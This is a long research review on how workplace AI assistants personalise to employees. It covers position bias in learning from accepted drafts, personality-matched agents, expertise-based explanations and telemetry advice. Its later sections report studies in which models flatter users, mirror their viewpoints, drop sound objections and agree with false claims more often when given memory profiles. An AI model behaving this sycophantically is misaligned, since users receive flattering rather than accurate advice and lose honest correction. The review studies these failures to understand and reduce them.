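The result in the table depends heavily on the examination rates. If the analyst examined the second draft 36% of the time instead of 30%, the two styles would tie at 0.50, and at any higher rate A would win. If the assistant assumed a rate of only 10%, B's corrected rate would be 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating small examination rates did little damage, while underestimating them could do a lot.

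A system can estimate how often the analyst examines each position by swapping items. If moving style A from first to second place cut its acceptances from 45 in 100 to 15, she would be examining the second place a third as often as the first. That ratio is enough to compare the styles. On a live search engine for scientific articles, the same researchers spent seven days swapping the top result with a random one from the first 21. They estimated that people examined the least-viewed positions about 12% as often as the top one. A ranking system trained on three weeks of weighted clicks then beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking.

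Deliberately swapping results sometimes puts a worse one on top. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by using old records from several ranking systems that happened to put the same result in different places. Their method is less accurate when the systems are very similar, because few results appear in different places.

If the order never varies, the data can't separate the effect of position from the employee's preference. The two are not identifiable, which means that more than one set of values fits the data. Style A's 45 acceptances fit an examination rate of 90% and a suitability of 0.5, but they fit 50% and 0.9 equally well. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show for a related family of models that separating the two requires the same items to appear in different positions, or at least items with similar features to do so. Assistants rarely write the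 same draft twice, so they would have to rely on the second condition and compare drafts of the same style, which may not be similar enough.

Automated evaluators can also learn to rely on the order of the replies. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator that was 94.9% accurate at picking the reply people preferred, in a test that always put that reply first. When the researchers tried both orders, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs.

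Even with the right rates and varied order, one employee may provide too little data. If the analyst had accepted B 14 times instead of 18, a difference that could easily be chance, B's corrected rate would be 0.47 and A would win. Weighting magnifies chance differences because each acceptance of B counts as more than three. In the simulations by Joachims and colleagues, raw clicks worked better than weighted ones when there were few clicks. The usual remedy is clipping, which caps the largest weights, making estimates steadier but adding some bias. The live search engine learned from more than 7,000 clicks by all its users, far more than the number of choices one analyst would make between drafts.

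### Where the position-based model fails

People who trust the top result may choose it even if it doesn't suit them. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, describes a model that allows for this by adding a second term for each position:

P(chosen) = a × P(suits the user) + b

Here a reflects how strongly choices at that position depend on suitability, and b is the extra chance of a choice unrelated to suitability. If 9 of A's 45 acceptances came from trust alone, the assistant should subtract them before dividing by 0.9, which lowers A's corrected rate from 0.50 to 0.40. This correction requires knowing the size of b.

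The method also fails when people compare all the options and pick one. Suppose the analyst's chance of choosing each of two drafts is proportional to how well it suits her. If both drafts score 0.4 for suitability, each has a 50% chance. If one improves to 0.8, its chance rises only to 67%, because it still competes with the other. Oosterhuis proved that no method that adjusts each click separately and then takes the average can fully correct such choices. The formula for pairs of drafts in the previous section fits them better, but it doesn't account for order.

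Finally, people can interact only with what a system displays, so no weighting can recover information about an option that nobody saw. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and de Rijke (2019) call this item selection bias in *Unbiased Learning to Rank*.

### When there is only one draft

Item selection bias is probably the more serious problem for workplace assistants, because an assistant often writes only one draft at a time. The analyst can use it, edit it or ask for another. If every draft is in style A, her acceptances show at most that A was good enough to use, not whether she would have preferred B.

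An employee may accept a draft that isn't good. If a supplier is waiting for an answer at the end of the day, she may send a draft that she would have rewritten in the morning. She may skim a long draft because checking it takes too much time, or keep a setting because it was already selected. A confident tone could have a similar effect. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research that found people tend to judge assertive answers as more factual than they are. In the extended model, these all add to b, the part of a choice that is unrelated to suitability.

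Position can also matter within a draft. If the analyst reads the opening closely and skims the rest, an unchanged last paragraph is weaker evidence of her preferences than an unchanged first one. CIPHER, the edit-learning algorithm described earlier, would count a draft she sent without reading as a success because she made no edits.

These examples apply findings about search results to a different kind of product, and it is still unclear how often each situation occurs in offices. Some of these situations would be easy to measure. For example, an assistant could record whether the analyst scrolled to the end of a draft before sending it.

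### Length, format and order in judgements of AI answers

In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted on pairs of AI answers, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Quality may explain part of this, because the three lowest-rated models often gave short answers.

Chen and colleagues separated these influences more carefully. They analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, which 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person saw up to four answers to the same request, so the researchers could compare answers while holding the request, the model and the position on the screen constant. They measured each feature in standard deviations, a unit of how much it typically varied between answers to the same request:

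| One standard deviation more of | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 points |
| Similarity of subject to the request | +3.69 points |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 points |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 points |

Length had a larger effect than similarity to the request. Length also helped when people compared two answers from the same model, though by only 1.84 points. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been partly right, because half of the answers had 57 words or fewer, and a longer one could have contained more information. Current assistants write much longer answers, so the size of the effect may have changed.

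The French study *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes in Compar:IA, a government-backed service where people compare two anonymous answers. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently associated with winning.

The best recent evidence on the effect of order comes from a study of AI summaries. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate how they felt about four Amazon products on a five-point scale. For each product, participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by a set of actual reviews, or the reverse, and rated the product again after each. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or clearly negative.

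On average, a summary moved people's opinions in its own direction by about 0.9 points if they read it before the reviews, but by about 0.4 points if they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. The purchases were imaginary and for a friend, and the experiment varied the order of two sources, not of two drafts. Still, if the analyst reads her assistant's summary before the delivery records, her later praise for a supplier may partly reflect the summary, and an assistant that stores that praise as her preference would be learning from its own output.

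### How a profile hardens

The assistant's output also determines which choices it can learn from next. Suppose it ignores the correction and, after the first 100 requests, writes only in style A because A leads by 45 to 18. If the analyst keeps accepting A at the same rate, the count after another 100 requests is 90 to 18. The lead looks much stronger, but the assistant has learned nothing new about B. This is the acceptance loop, in which the assistant shows what she accepted before, so she accepts it again, and the profile becomes harder to change.

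A memory system can make the loop worse by reducing the count to a note such as "User prefers style A", which leaves out that A always came first and how often she looked at B. Without those details, nobody can apply the correction, and anyone checking the profile would see only a plausible statement.

The closest research again concerns search. Hager and colleagues investigated why some systems that learn from clicks get worse as the ranking that produced the clicks gets better. In simulations and mathematical analysis, they found that the old ranking does no harm if the new system models user behaviour accurately and the order of results varies enough. If the model is inaccurate, the old ranking can amplify its errors, particularly when they are related to where items appeared. The loop is therefore avoidable in principle, but an assistant that shows only one draft and treats a hurried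 acceptance as approval meets neither condition.

A system in such a loop can also look accurate. In the eye-tracking study, Joachims and colleagues tested a rule that assumes a clicked result is better than the unclicked one just below it. If someone had clicked on the first result every time without reading anything, the rule would still have agreed with the judges in 62.4% of cases, because Google's order was already better than random.

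Choices that go against the displayed order are more informative. If someone skips a result and clicks on a lower one, she has probably seen the higher result and rejected it. Preferences inferred from such clicks agreed with the judges about 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. If the analyst rejects a draft in style A and asks for a shorter one, that request deserves more weight than several acceptances. But an assistant shouldn't learn from such choices alone. Joachims and colleagues warn that they can only contradict the existing order, so a system trained only on them tends to reverse it.

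### Bias or settled liking

Some people really prefer long answers, headings or bold text. If the analyst finds a delivery date faster under a heading, an assistant that removed the effect of format from her choices would also remove a real preference. *What Wins a Vote?* notes the same difficulty in an earlier attempt to adjust the rankings of LMArena, another voting site, for length and formatting. The adjustment changed the rankings but couldn't show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

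One way to tell them apart is to change the presentation. In the example, if B moved to first place and she examined it 90% of the time, the position-based model predicts that she would accept B 54 times in 100, while her acceptances of A, now in second place, would fall to 15. If she kept choosing A in either position and had time to read both drafts, the assistant would have good reason to respect that choice.

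Chen and colleagues found evidence that such stable preferences exist. People differed considerably in how much they rewarded length. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person's ratings varied, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. Someone one standard deviation below the average would reward length about a quarter as much as the average person.

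Identifying these people is much harder. Participants had a median of six conversations each. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two sets had an average correlation of only 0.02. Predictions of which answer someone would rate higher started at 65.8% accuracy. Adding personal information raised that by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer raised it by 1.11 points. A few accepted long drafts are probably too little evidence for an assistant to infer that an employee prefers long drafts.

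Specific requests were a better guide. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favored length less in later ones, while their general priorities, such as how much they valued factual answers over creative ones, didn't predict this. The reasons people gave for their choices were also of limited use, because they reflected perceived qualities such as helpfulness much more closely than measurable features such as length. Someone who chose an answer because it was long may sincerely say she chose it because it was helpful. Asking "Would you like these shorter?" is therefore probably more useful than asking "Why did you choose this one?"

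## Does adapting to the individual make people work better?

An assistant could learn which drafts a procurement analyst likes without helping her choose better suppliers. To find out whether personalisation improves work, researchers have to measure the work, for instance by marking answers right or wrong or asking strangers to rate the result. Satisfaction and trust are easier to measure because a short questionnaire is enough, but they show how people felt about the assistant rather than what they achieved with it.

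### Matching the AI's personality to the person's

The best evidence on output comes from *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2026), an experiment that paired 1,258 people in the United States with AI agents to make ads for a real think tank's annual report. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and participants learned for certain only after the task that their partner was an AI.

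The researchers described personality with the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to react strongly to stress and uncertainty). Participants answered ten questions about themselves. Each agent received a prompt that made it high or low on each trait at random, so participants' preferences did not affect which kind of partner they got.

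About 1,200 other people then rated the ads' text and images and how likely they would be to click. With five traits on each side, there are 25 possible pairings, and a few would look important by chance, so Ju and Aral corrected for the number of comparisons. These pairings still stood out:

| People high in | Relatively better ads with agents high in | Relatively worse ads with agents high in |
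|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Extraversion (text) | Conscientiousness (text, images, likely clicks) |
| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness (text), openness (images) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Openness | Conscientiousness (text) | Agreeableness (text) |
| Agreeableness | – | Extraversion (text), openness (images) |
| Neuroticism | – | Conscientiousness (likely clicks) |

An entry in the "better" column doesn't have to mean that the agent's trait helped. In the researchers' statistical model, leaving the other traits aside, the effect of giving someone an agent that is high rather than low on a trait is:

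effect = β(agent's trait) + β(pairing) × T

T is the person's own score on a trait, from 0 to 1. The table reflects only β(pairing), which is how much the effect of the agent's trait changes between someone who scores 0 and someone who scores 1. If β(agent's trait) is −0.3 and β(pairing) is +0.2, the agent's trait lowers quality by 0.3 points for people who score 0 and by 0.1 for people who score 1. The pairing would look favourable in the table even though the agent's trait lowers quality for everyone. This could matter here because conscientious agents lowered text quality on average across all participants.

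On an index that combined the ratings, the three pairings with the strongest effects all lowered quality. Extraverted people with conscientious agents made the worst ads, followed by conscientious people with agreeable agents and neurotic people with conscientious agents. The paper shows most clearly which pairings to avoid. Extraverted agents improved the text on average, so a firm might gain something without personalising at all. Ju and Aral did not compare matched agents with a single well-chosen agent for everybody.

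The researchers suspect that in the bad pairings the agent carried out the person's plan without asking whether it was a good one. When a language model labelled the chat messages, the differences fit this explanation but were tiny. With extraverted people, for example, conscientious agents scored 0.331 for questioning and less conscientious ones scored 0.335.

The researchers also ran 2,000 ads on the social network X, which showed them nearly five million times. According to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), higher text quality raised the click-through rate by about 7% and cut the cost of a click by about 30 cents, so the quality ratings did reflect something that matters to advertisers. These figures measure the effect of better text, so they don't show how many clicks a firm would gain by matching its staff with agents. Ads from one pairing,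 neurotic people with neurotic agents, drew more clicks even after the researchers accounted for ad quality.

Agreeable people submitted more ads when they worked with open agents, but the images were worse. After the task, participants filled in a 35-item questionnaire on teamwork, and no single pairing had a detectable effect on their answers after statistical correction. If Ju and Aral had relied on the questionnaire alone, they would have missed most of the pairings' effects on the ads.

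The experiment was very different from using an assistant that learns about an employee. The researchers assigned the agents' traits at random and did not test a method for choosing a good match. Every agent was prompted to have a personality, so there was no ordinary assistant for comparison. The traits also stayed fixed, and the experiment covered only one session on one kind of task. A workplace assistant would have to infer the analyst's personality from her messages, possibly wrongly, and then choose a manner that suits contract comparisons. The advertising results may not hold for that work.

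Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest in the answer, which they disclose in the paper. They founded Pairium, a company that provides AI personalisation services. They registered their main analyses in advance and published their data, so other researchers can check the results.

The benefit of having an AI partner is easy to confuse with the benefit of having one matched to the individual. In a companion experiment, Ju and Aral (2026) found in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that people working with an agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people working with another person. Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* (2025) reported an earlier figure of 60% just after describing agents fine-tuned for different personality types. Both figures compare AI partners with human ones, so neither measures the benefit of matching.

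### Fitting explanations to what a person knows

An assistant can also adapt to expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Adobe with an assistant that answers questions about a customer data platform. The assistant gave novices plain language, more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short, technical answers. The researchers estimated each person's expertise from their role and experience instead of having the assistant infer it.

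Sixteen users of the platform took two tests of eight questions from certification exams, with ten minutes for each. They had the personalised assistant for one test and the ordinary version for the other. Three experts didn't use the assistant at all, which left 13 people. The scores count only the questions on which someone consulted it:

| | Ordinary assistant | Personalised assistant |
|---|---|---|
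| Novices (5 people) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate users (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Overall | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The overall gain is 3.9 percentage points. Each test had eight questions, so each question was worth 12.5 points and the average gain is less than a third of a question. With 13 people, a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

Participants also used the answers differently. They said the assistant had simply given them the answer on 23% of questions, down from 47%, and that they had worked it out from the response on 35%, up from 18%. Li and colleagues think this might reflect deeper thinking. But guessing also rose, from 35% to 42%, so the personalised responses may just have been less direct.

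People rated the personalised assistant as more helpful (3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.84) but harder to understand. They reported less time pressure and effort, but more mental demand and frustration. The researchers attribute these drawbacks to the longer answers that novices received and the extra time the system took to produce them. When four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without being timed, they found the personalised one more helpful 79% of the time and easier to understand 86% of the time. An explanation that suits the analyst on a quiet morning could slow her down before a deadline, which is a good reason to let her shorten it.

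The experiment also showed how assistants that infer expertise can misjudge it. In the company's earlier records, experts had written longer questions with more jargon than intermediate users. In the test, novices wrote the longer, more jargon-heavy questions, because they often copied the wording of the exam. Their questions averaged 20 words, compared with 11 for experts. Software that relied on length and jargon would have mistaken the novices for experts and given them the shortest, most technical answers.

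### Advice based on work records

Some assistants adapt to telemetry, the records that software automatically keeps of how people use it, such as how many meetings they attend and when they send emails. *From User Surveys to Telemetry-Driven AI Agents* (Nepal, Hernandez and colleagues, 2024), a study led from Microsoft, began with a survey of 363 employees of a large technology company. Of these, 280 thought an AI productivity agent would be useful to them. Of those 280, 75% wanted moderate to high personalisation, and 73% were comfortable sharing high-level telemetry to get better guidance.

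The researchers then built an agent on GPT-4 that gave advice based on a person's own telemetry. It might point out that she spent her most productive hours on email. Forty other employees tried this agent, a dashboard of charts, and a written summary, in random order. Thirty-two agreed that the agent gave useful tips, and 30 agreed that it fitted its suggestions to their situation. But 22 ranked the dashboard first, compared with 11 for the agent and 7 for the summary. One participant wanted to see the data in charts before asking the agent follow-up questions.

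People spent about five minutes with the agent and one minute with the dashboard. The researchers treat the longer time as a sign of deeper engagement, but the agent took an average of 33 seconds to reply, so part of that time was spent waiting. All three versions used the person's own data, so the rankings compare ways of presenting personal information and can't show whether personalising it helped. Nepal and colleagues also say that they studied preferences and experiences, not gains in productivity. An employee may find it useful to hear that her meetings run long but not change them.

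In the survey, 60% of those who wanted an agent preferred it to make suggestions unprompted, while 27.5% wanted help only when they asked. In *What Can You Do?* (2016), a field study from well before today's language models, Liao, Davis and colleagues gave employees a prototype agent that helped them find work-related information, and followed its use for 17 days. The agent's unprompted messages risked interrupting people, especially those who generally disliked interruptions at work. Employees also differed in how much they wanted to chat with the agent as if it were a person. The researchers could infer both this preference and the dislike of interruptions from employees' behaviour.

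tesschin, in *CA paper No.3*, a set of reading notes on the study, adds that feeling interrupted predicted people's opinions of the agent better than finding it friendly did. How well the system worked predicted them best of all. People with busy schedules and many contacts disliked unprompted messages more. If that still holds, an assistant should probably learn when to stay quiet before it learns to be charming. However, these results concern opinions of the agent, and an interruption can annoy someone and still prevent a mistake.

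### Why trust is not evidence of better work

People may trust an assistant more for reasons unrelated to how good it is. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes about a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich. They randomly assigned the model a prompt that made it extraverted or introverted, and for or against the proposal.

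Participants trusted the model more when it shared their opinion, and found it more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to. On a standardised scale where 0 means no relationship, the link with matching opinions was 0.22 for trust, 0.19 for competence and 0.16 for satisfaction. These effects were modest but clearly larger than those of matching personalities. Matching the model to people's level of extraversion didn't reliably please them. Extraverts and introverts rated the extraverted model about equally, and introverts rated the introverted one lower than extraverts did.

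The most telling result is that people rated the model as more competent when it agreed with them. The same model argued both sides, and each person was randomly assigned a side to hear, so agreement alone raised the ratings. The analyst might likewise think better of her assistant because it praises supplier A, even if its comparison is no more accurate. Nobody in the experiment produced any work or answered a question with a correct answer, so it is unclear whether the higher trust was deserved.

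Participants' impressions of how persuasive the model was were also unreliable. They rated it as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further after a conversation with a model that disagreed. Eder and colleagues considered whether people who agreed with the model moved less because they were already at the end of the scale. Only 3% had started there, so that is unlikely to be the main reason.

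Of these adaptations, only personality pairing and expertise-based explanations have any evidence of improving real people's work, and the evidence on explanations comes from 13 people. Learning from edits could also save effort, but the large savings reported for CIPHER came from a simulated user. The evidence on telemetry-based advice, message timing and tone is about what people like. Such preferences can justify adapting a layout, but not matching the analyst's opinions.

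None of these studies measured the output of employees whose assistant had learned about them through months of ordinary work. An employer that judges assistants by satisfaction surveys instead could favour one that agrees with employees even when they are wrong.

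## Does knowing the user make the assistant agree too readily?

Agreement is often the right response. If the procurement analyst says that supplier A answers emails faster than B or C, and the company's records confirm it, a good assistant agrees. A test that counted every such reply as sycophancy would give better scores to assistants that disagree with users who are right. Researchers therefore have to decide when agreement becomes excessive, and they have used different criteria.

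### What counts as too much agreement

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish agreement sycophancy from perspective sycophancy. An assistant shows agreement sycophancy when it excessively mirrors the user's positive self-image, by flattering them or approving too readily. Suppose the analyst gave A two weeks to prepare a quotation and B two days, and then asks whether she treated B unfairly. An assistant that tells her she was just being efficient is showing agreement sycophancy.

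Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint, close to what Staiman and Zhou call perspective mirroring. Suppose an employee asks for a neutral briefing on the pros and cons of relying on a single supplier. If the assistant has inferred that she values long relationships, it might write three paragraphs about trust and mention price competition only in the last line. The briefing would then reflect her viewpoint, even though the assistant hasn't endorsed anything she said.

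Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measure inappropriate agreement instead. (Their lead author is not the lead author of the Microsoft study of employees' preferences for tone.) A model agrees inappropriately when it goes along with something the user asserts, wants or believes about herself when it should have pushed back or at least added a caveat. Say the analyst writes, "A is never late, so draft the contract without delivery penalties," and the records show four late deliveries. An assistant that drafts the contract without mentioning them has agreed inappropriately, even if it never told her she was right.

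To apply this definition, the Meta team first gives each claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable, and then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In one example, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The assistant objects, the user insists that he has done his research, and the assistant says "Fair enough" and starts comparing lenders. The assistant was wrong to drop a sound objection when the user had given no new argument, even if its advice about lenders is accurate.

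Specialists don't agree on these boundaries. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* cites a 2026 survey of experts who considered sycophancy a significant problem but differed substantially on which behaviours count as sycophantic. There is also a case for treating tone separately. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that separates numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, the flattery and reassurance around an answer. The researchers suspect that some verbal sycophancy could help, for instance by encouraging an unsure new employee, but they have no results yet.

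Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that people often flatter in front of others, who can notice it and laugh, while an assistant's flattery usually reaches only the user. They also observe that language models mostly agree with a position only after the user has stated it. An assistant with memory could agree with her even when she asks an open question, because it may already have a record of her position.

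### Real conversations and memory profiles

Jain and colleagues tested whether this happens with real users. They had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 messages each, and the conversations came to about 34,000 tokens per person.

The researchers then asked five models ten standard questions adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the person behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

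Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile, a set of notes that a model had extracted from those conversations:

| | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with real conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
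| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

The share of replies in which Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault rose from 30% to roughly 75% when it had a profile of the user. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than what the model knows about the user. The experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile. It also used a simple memory system, because researchers can't test the ones in commercial products through the usual developer access.

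Another result suggests that knowledge of the user explains only part of the increase. The researchers gave the models conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, with no information about the student. Sycophantic replies still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, the increases were close to those from the real conversations. How accurately a model could describe the student's personality also made no significant difference.

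By contrast, giving the models a student's conversations made no significant difference to perspective sycophancy on average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the conversations. The students then rated, on a four-point scale, how close each explanation came to their own political views.

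But the students also rated how well each model had guessed their politics, and the more accurate the guess, the closer the explanation came to the student's views. A model that had guessed very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher than one that had inferred nothing. Claude's guess was at least somewhat accurate for 45% of the students and GPT's for 71%.

Two weeks of homework and recipe questions reveal little about someone's politics, but a year of emails about suppliers would reveal a great deal about which suppliers the analyst likes. An assistant may therefore mirror her on her own subject more easily than these models mirrored the students. This is an extrapolation, since Jain and colleagues tested no work questions.

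### Adviser or peer

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, asked whether personalisation's effect on agreement depends on the assistant's role. They separate affective alignment (warmth, validation and softened language) from epistemic alignment (whether the model adopts the user's beliefs or gives up its own position). Ideally, personalisation would change only affective alignment.

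They tested nine models on five sets of questions. In the personalised version of each question, the model also received a short description of an invented person, with details such as age, job status and personality. The researchers drew these descriptions at random, so they had nothing to do with the question. GPT-4o mini then compared the personalised reply with the ordinary one. A score of 50% means that personalisation made no difference:

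| Task | Quality compared | Personalised reply had more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| | Softened language | 70.0% |
| | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Moral judgment | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| | Softened language | 68.3% |
| | Acceptance of the user's framing | 50.9% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

When giving personal advice, the models became gentler but also more likely to question how the user saw the problem. Kelley and Riedl think the description of the user gave the models something to base a diagnosis on. If the analyst asks how to tell B that it has lost the contract, an assistant that has been told she makes decisions quickly might ask whether she has compared the offers. Such a challenge can be useful or presumptuous, and the study didn't check whether the models' challenges were right.

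In debates, the models conceded more when they had a description of the user. They defended an assigned position, and the user replied only "I strongly disagree with your argument" or "I strongly agree". The description made the models' replies more open in both cases. On this evidence, an assistant that reviews the analyst's plan might become more independent as it learns about her, but one that debates a shortlist with her as a colleague would might give in sooner.

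The difference between the roles may come partly from how responses were labeled. In the debates, the judge's instructions defined openness largely by words such as "might" and "perhaps", by questions and by invitations to discuss. The same kind of softened language rose in the advice tasks too, but there it counted as affective. The researchers also never gave a model the same question in both roles, so the effect of the role can't be separated from the effect of the task.

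Longer exchanges better test whether a model gives up its position. Kelley and Riedl had one model, Qwen3 235B, argue against a copy of itself for ten rounds. It changed sides more often as the rounds went on, and giving it a description of its opponent didn't significantly increase how often it did so. It changed sides significantly more often when the opponent based each argument on personal experience, such as its family, its values and its stake in the matter. The same happened when a user with a long-term goal kept pressing for an easier option that would undermine that goal. An employee who writes "I've worked with A for six years and they have never let me down" in a chat may therefore influence the assistant more than the same fact would in a profile.

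Kelley and Riedl also tested models on questions with a correct answer, using multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy. When the user stated a firm belief in a wrong option, this led models to give wrong answers, but adding a description of the user didn't systematically make the problem worse. None of the descriptions included the mistaken belief itself, though an assistant's memory might.

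### A profile just before the question

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more of these conditions at once. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message combined a claim that deserved some resistance with some pressure to accept it, such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions, and another model graded the replies. On 299 test cases, the grader agreed with the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, the grader had flagged a reply that the researchers let pass, so the absolute rates are probably somewhat too high.

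| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation in the user's voice | +3.53 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Only the conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |

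A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the claim. Putting a 32,000-token conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect. The researchers suggest that text may lose influence with distance, or that a personal conversation may already contain much of what is in the profile. The maths conversation contained nothing about the user but also weakened the effect, which suggests that distance matters.

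In a request like the analyst's supplier comparison, the quotations and delivery records might come between her notes and her question. They could reduce the notes' influence a little, though a few quotations are much shorter than 32,000 tokens.

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice to use a profile. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims, where a mistake would do more harm, as for medium-stakes ones (6.99 and 6.94 points).

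How users phrased their messages also made a large difference. Without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that the matter was settled or that they wanted validation, compared with 14.0% from users who invited criticism. That gap of about 20 points is nearly three times the average effect of a profile. The analyst can probably get a more honest comparison by asking "What am I missing about A?" than by deleting her notes and writing "A is obviously the best, right?"

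Bhattacharjee and colleagues say their figures likely overstate what happens in ordinary use, because their invented people express themselves more clearly and consistently than real ones, and because the researchers wrote every message to touch on something in the person's profile.

### Why the figures are so far apart

An increase of 45 points and an increase of 7 points look like a contradiction, but the studies measured different things:

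| | Source of the profile | What the user said | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Students' real chats | Described a conflict they had handled badly | Share of replies that found no fault |
| Kelley and Riedl | Invented people, assigned at random | Asked for advice, debated or answered a test | Which of two replies was softer or gave more ground |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Invented people who matched the message | Made a doubtful claim and pressed for agreement | Share of replies that failed to challenge the claim |

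Both increases are in percentage points, the absolute difference between two rates. Expressing them as relative changes can give a different impression. Gemini's rise from 30% to about 75% is a relative increase of 150%. In the Meta study, the average rate without a profile was around 22%, so a rise of 7 points is a relative increase of about a third. The lowest starting rate for any model in that study was 0.18%. A rise of 0.3 points would more than double that rate but still leave it below half a percent.

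The profiles also differed. Jain and colleagues used students' real chats, but asked the models about conflicts that weren't the students' own. Kelley and Riedl's random profiles softened the models' language, while a mismatched profile in the Meta study hardly affected whether models challenged a claim. Both results can hold, because an assistant can become gentler without conceding anything. Instructions also matter, because Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models what to do with the profile, while Jain and colleagues told them to personalise.

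Finally, the effect depends on the type of question. Agreement increased most on questions like "Was I wrong?", which leave a model much more room to agree with the user than multiple-choice questions do. Much of the analyst's work lies between these two types. The number of late deliveries is a fact, but whether they should count against A in the renewal is a judgment, and she may not notice when the assistant moves from reporting facts to making judgments.

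### Where the tendency comes from

A common explanation blames human ratings. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, so if people prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked this in three public collections of such ratings: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They compared how far the preferred and the rejected answer went along with the user:

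| | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People favoured agreement only modestly, and ties were the most common result. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. This makes human ratings a weaker explanation for excessive agreement than people often suppose, though they may still contribute. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The researchers didn't train a model on these ratings, so they can't say how much training would amplify a small preference. A model could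 also generalise too broadly from examples where agreement was appropriate and learn to agree in other cases too.

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to grade answers, and the grading instructions, or rubric, can themselves reward agreeing with the user. The Meta team asked a model to write rubrics for desirable qualities, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

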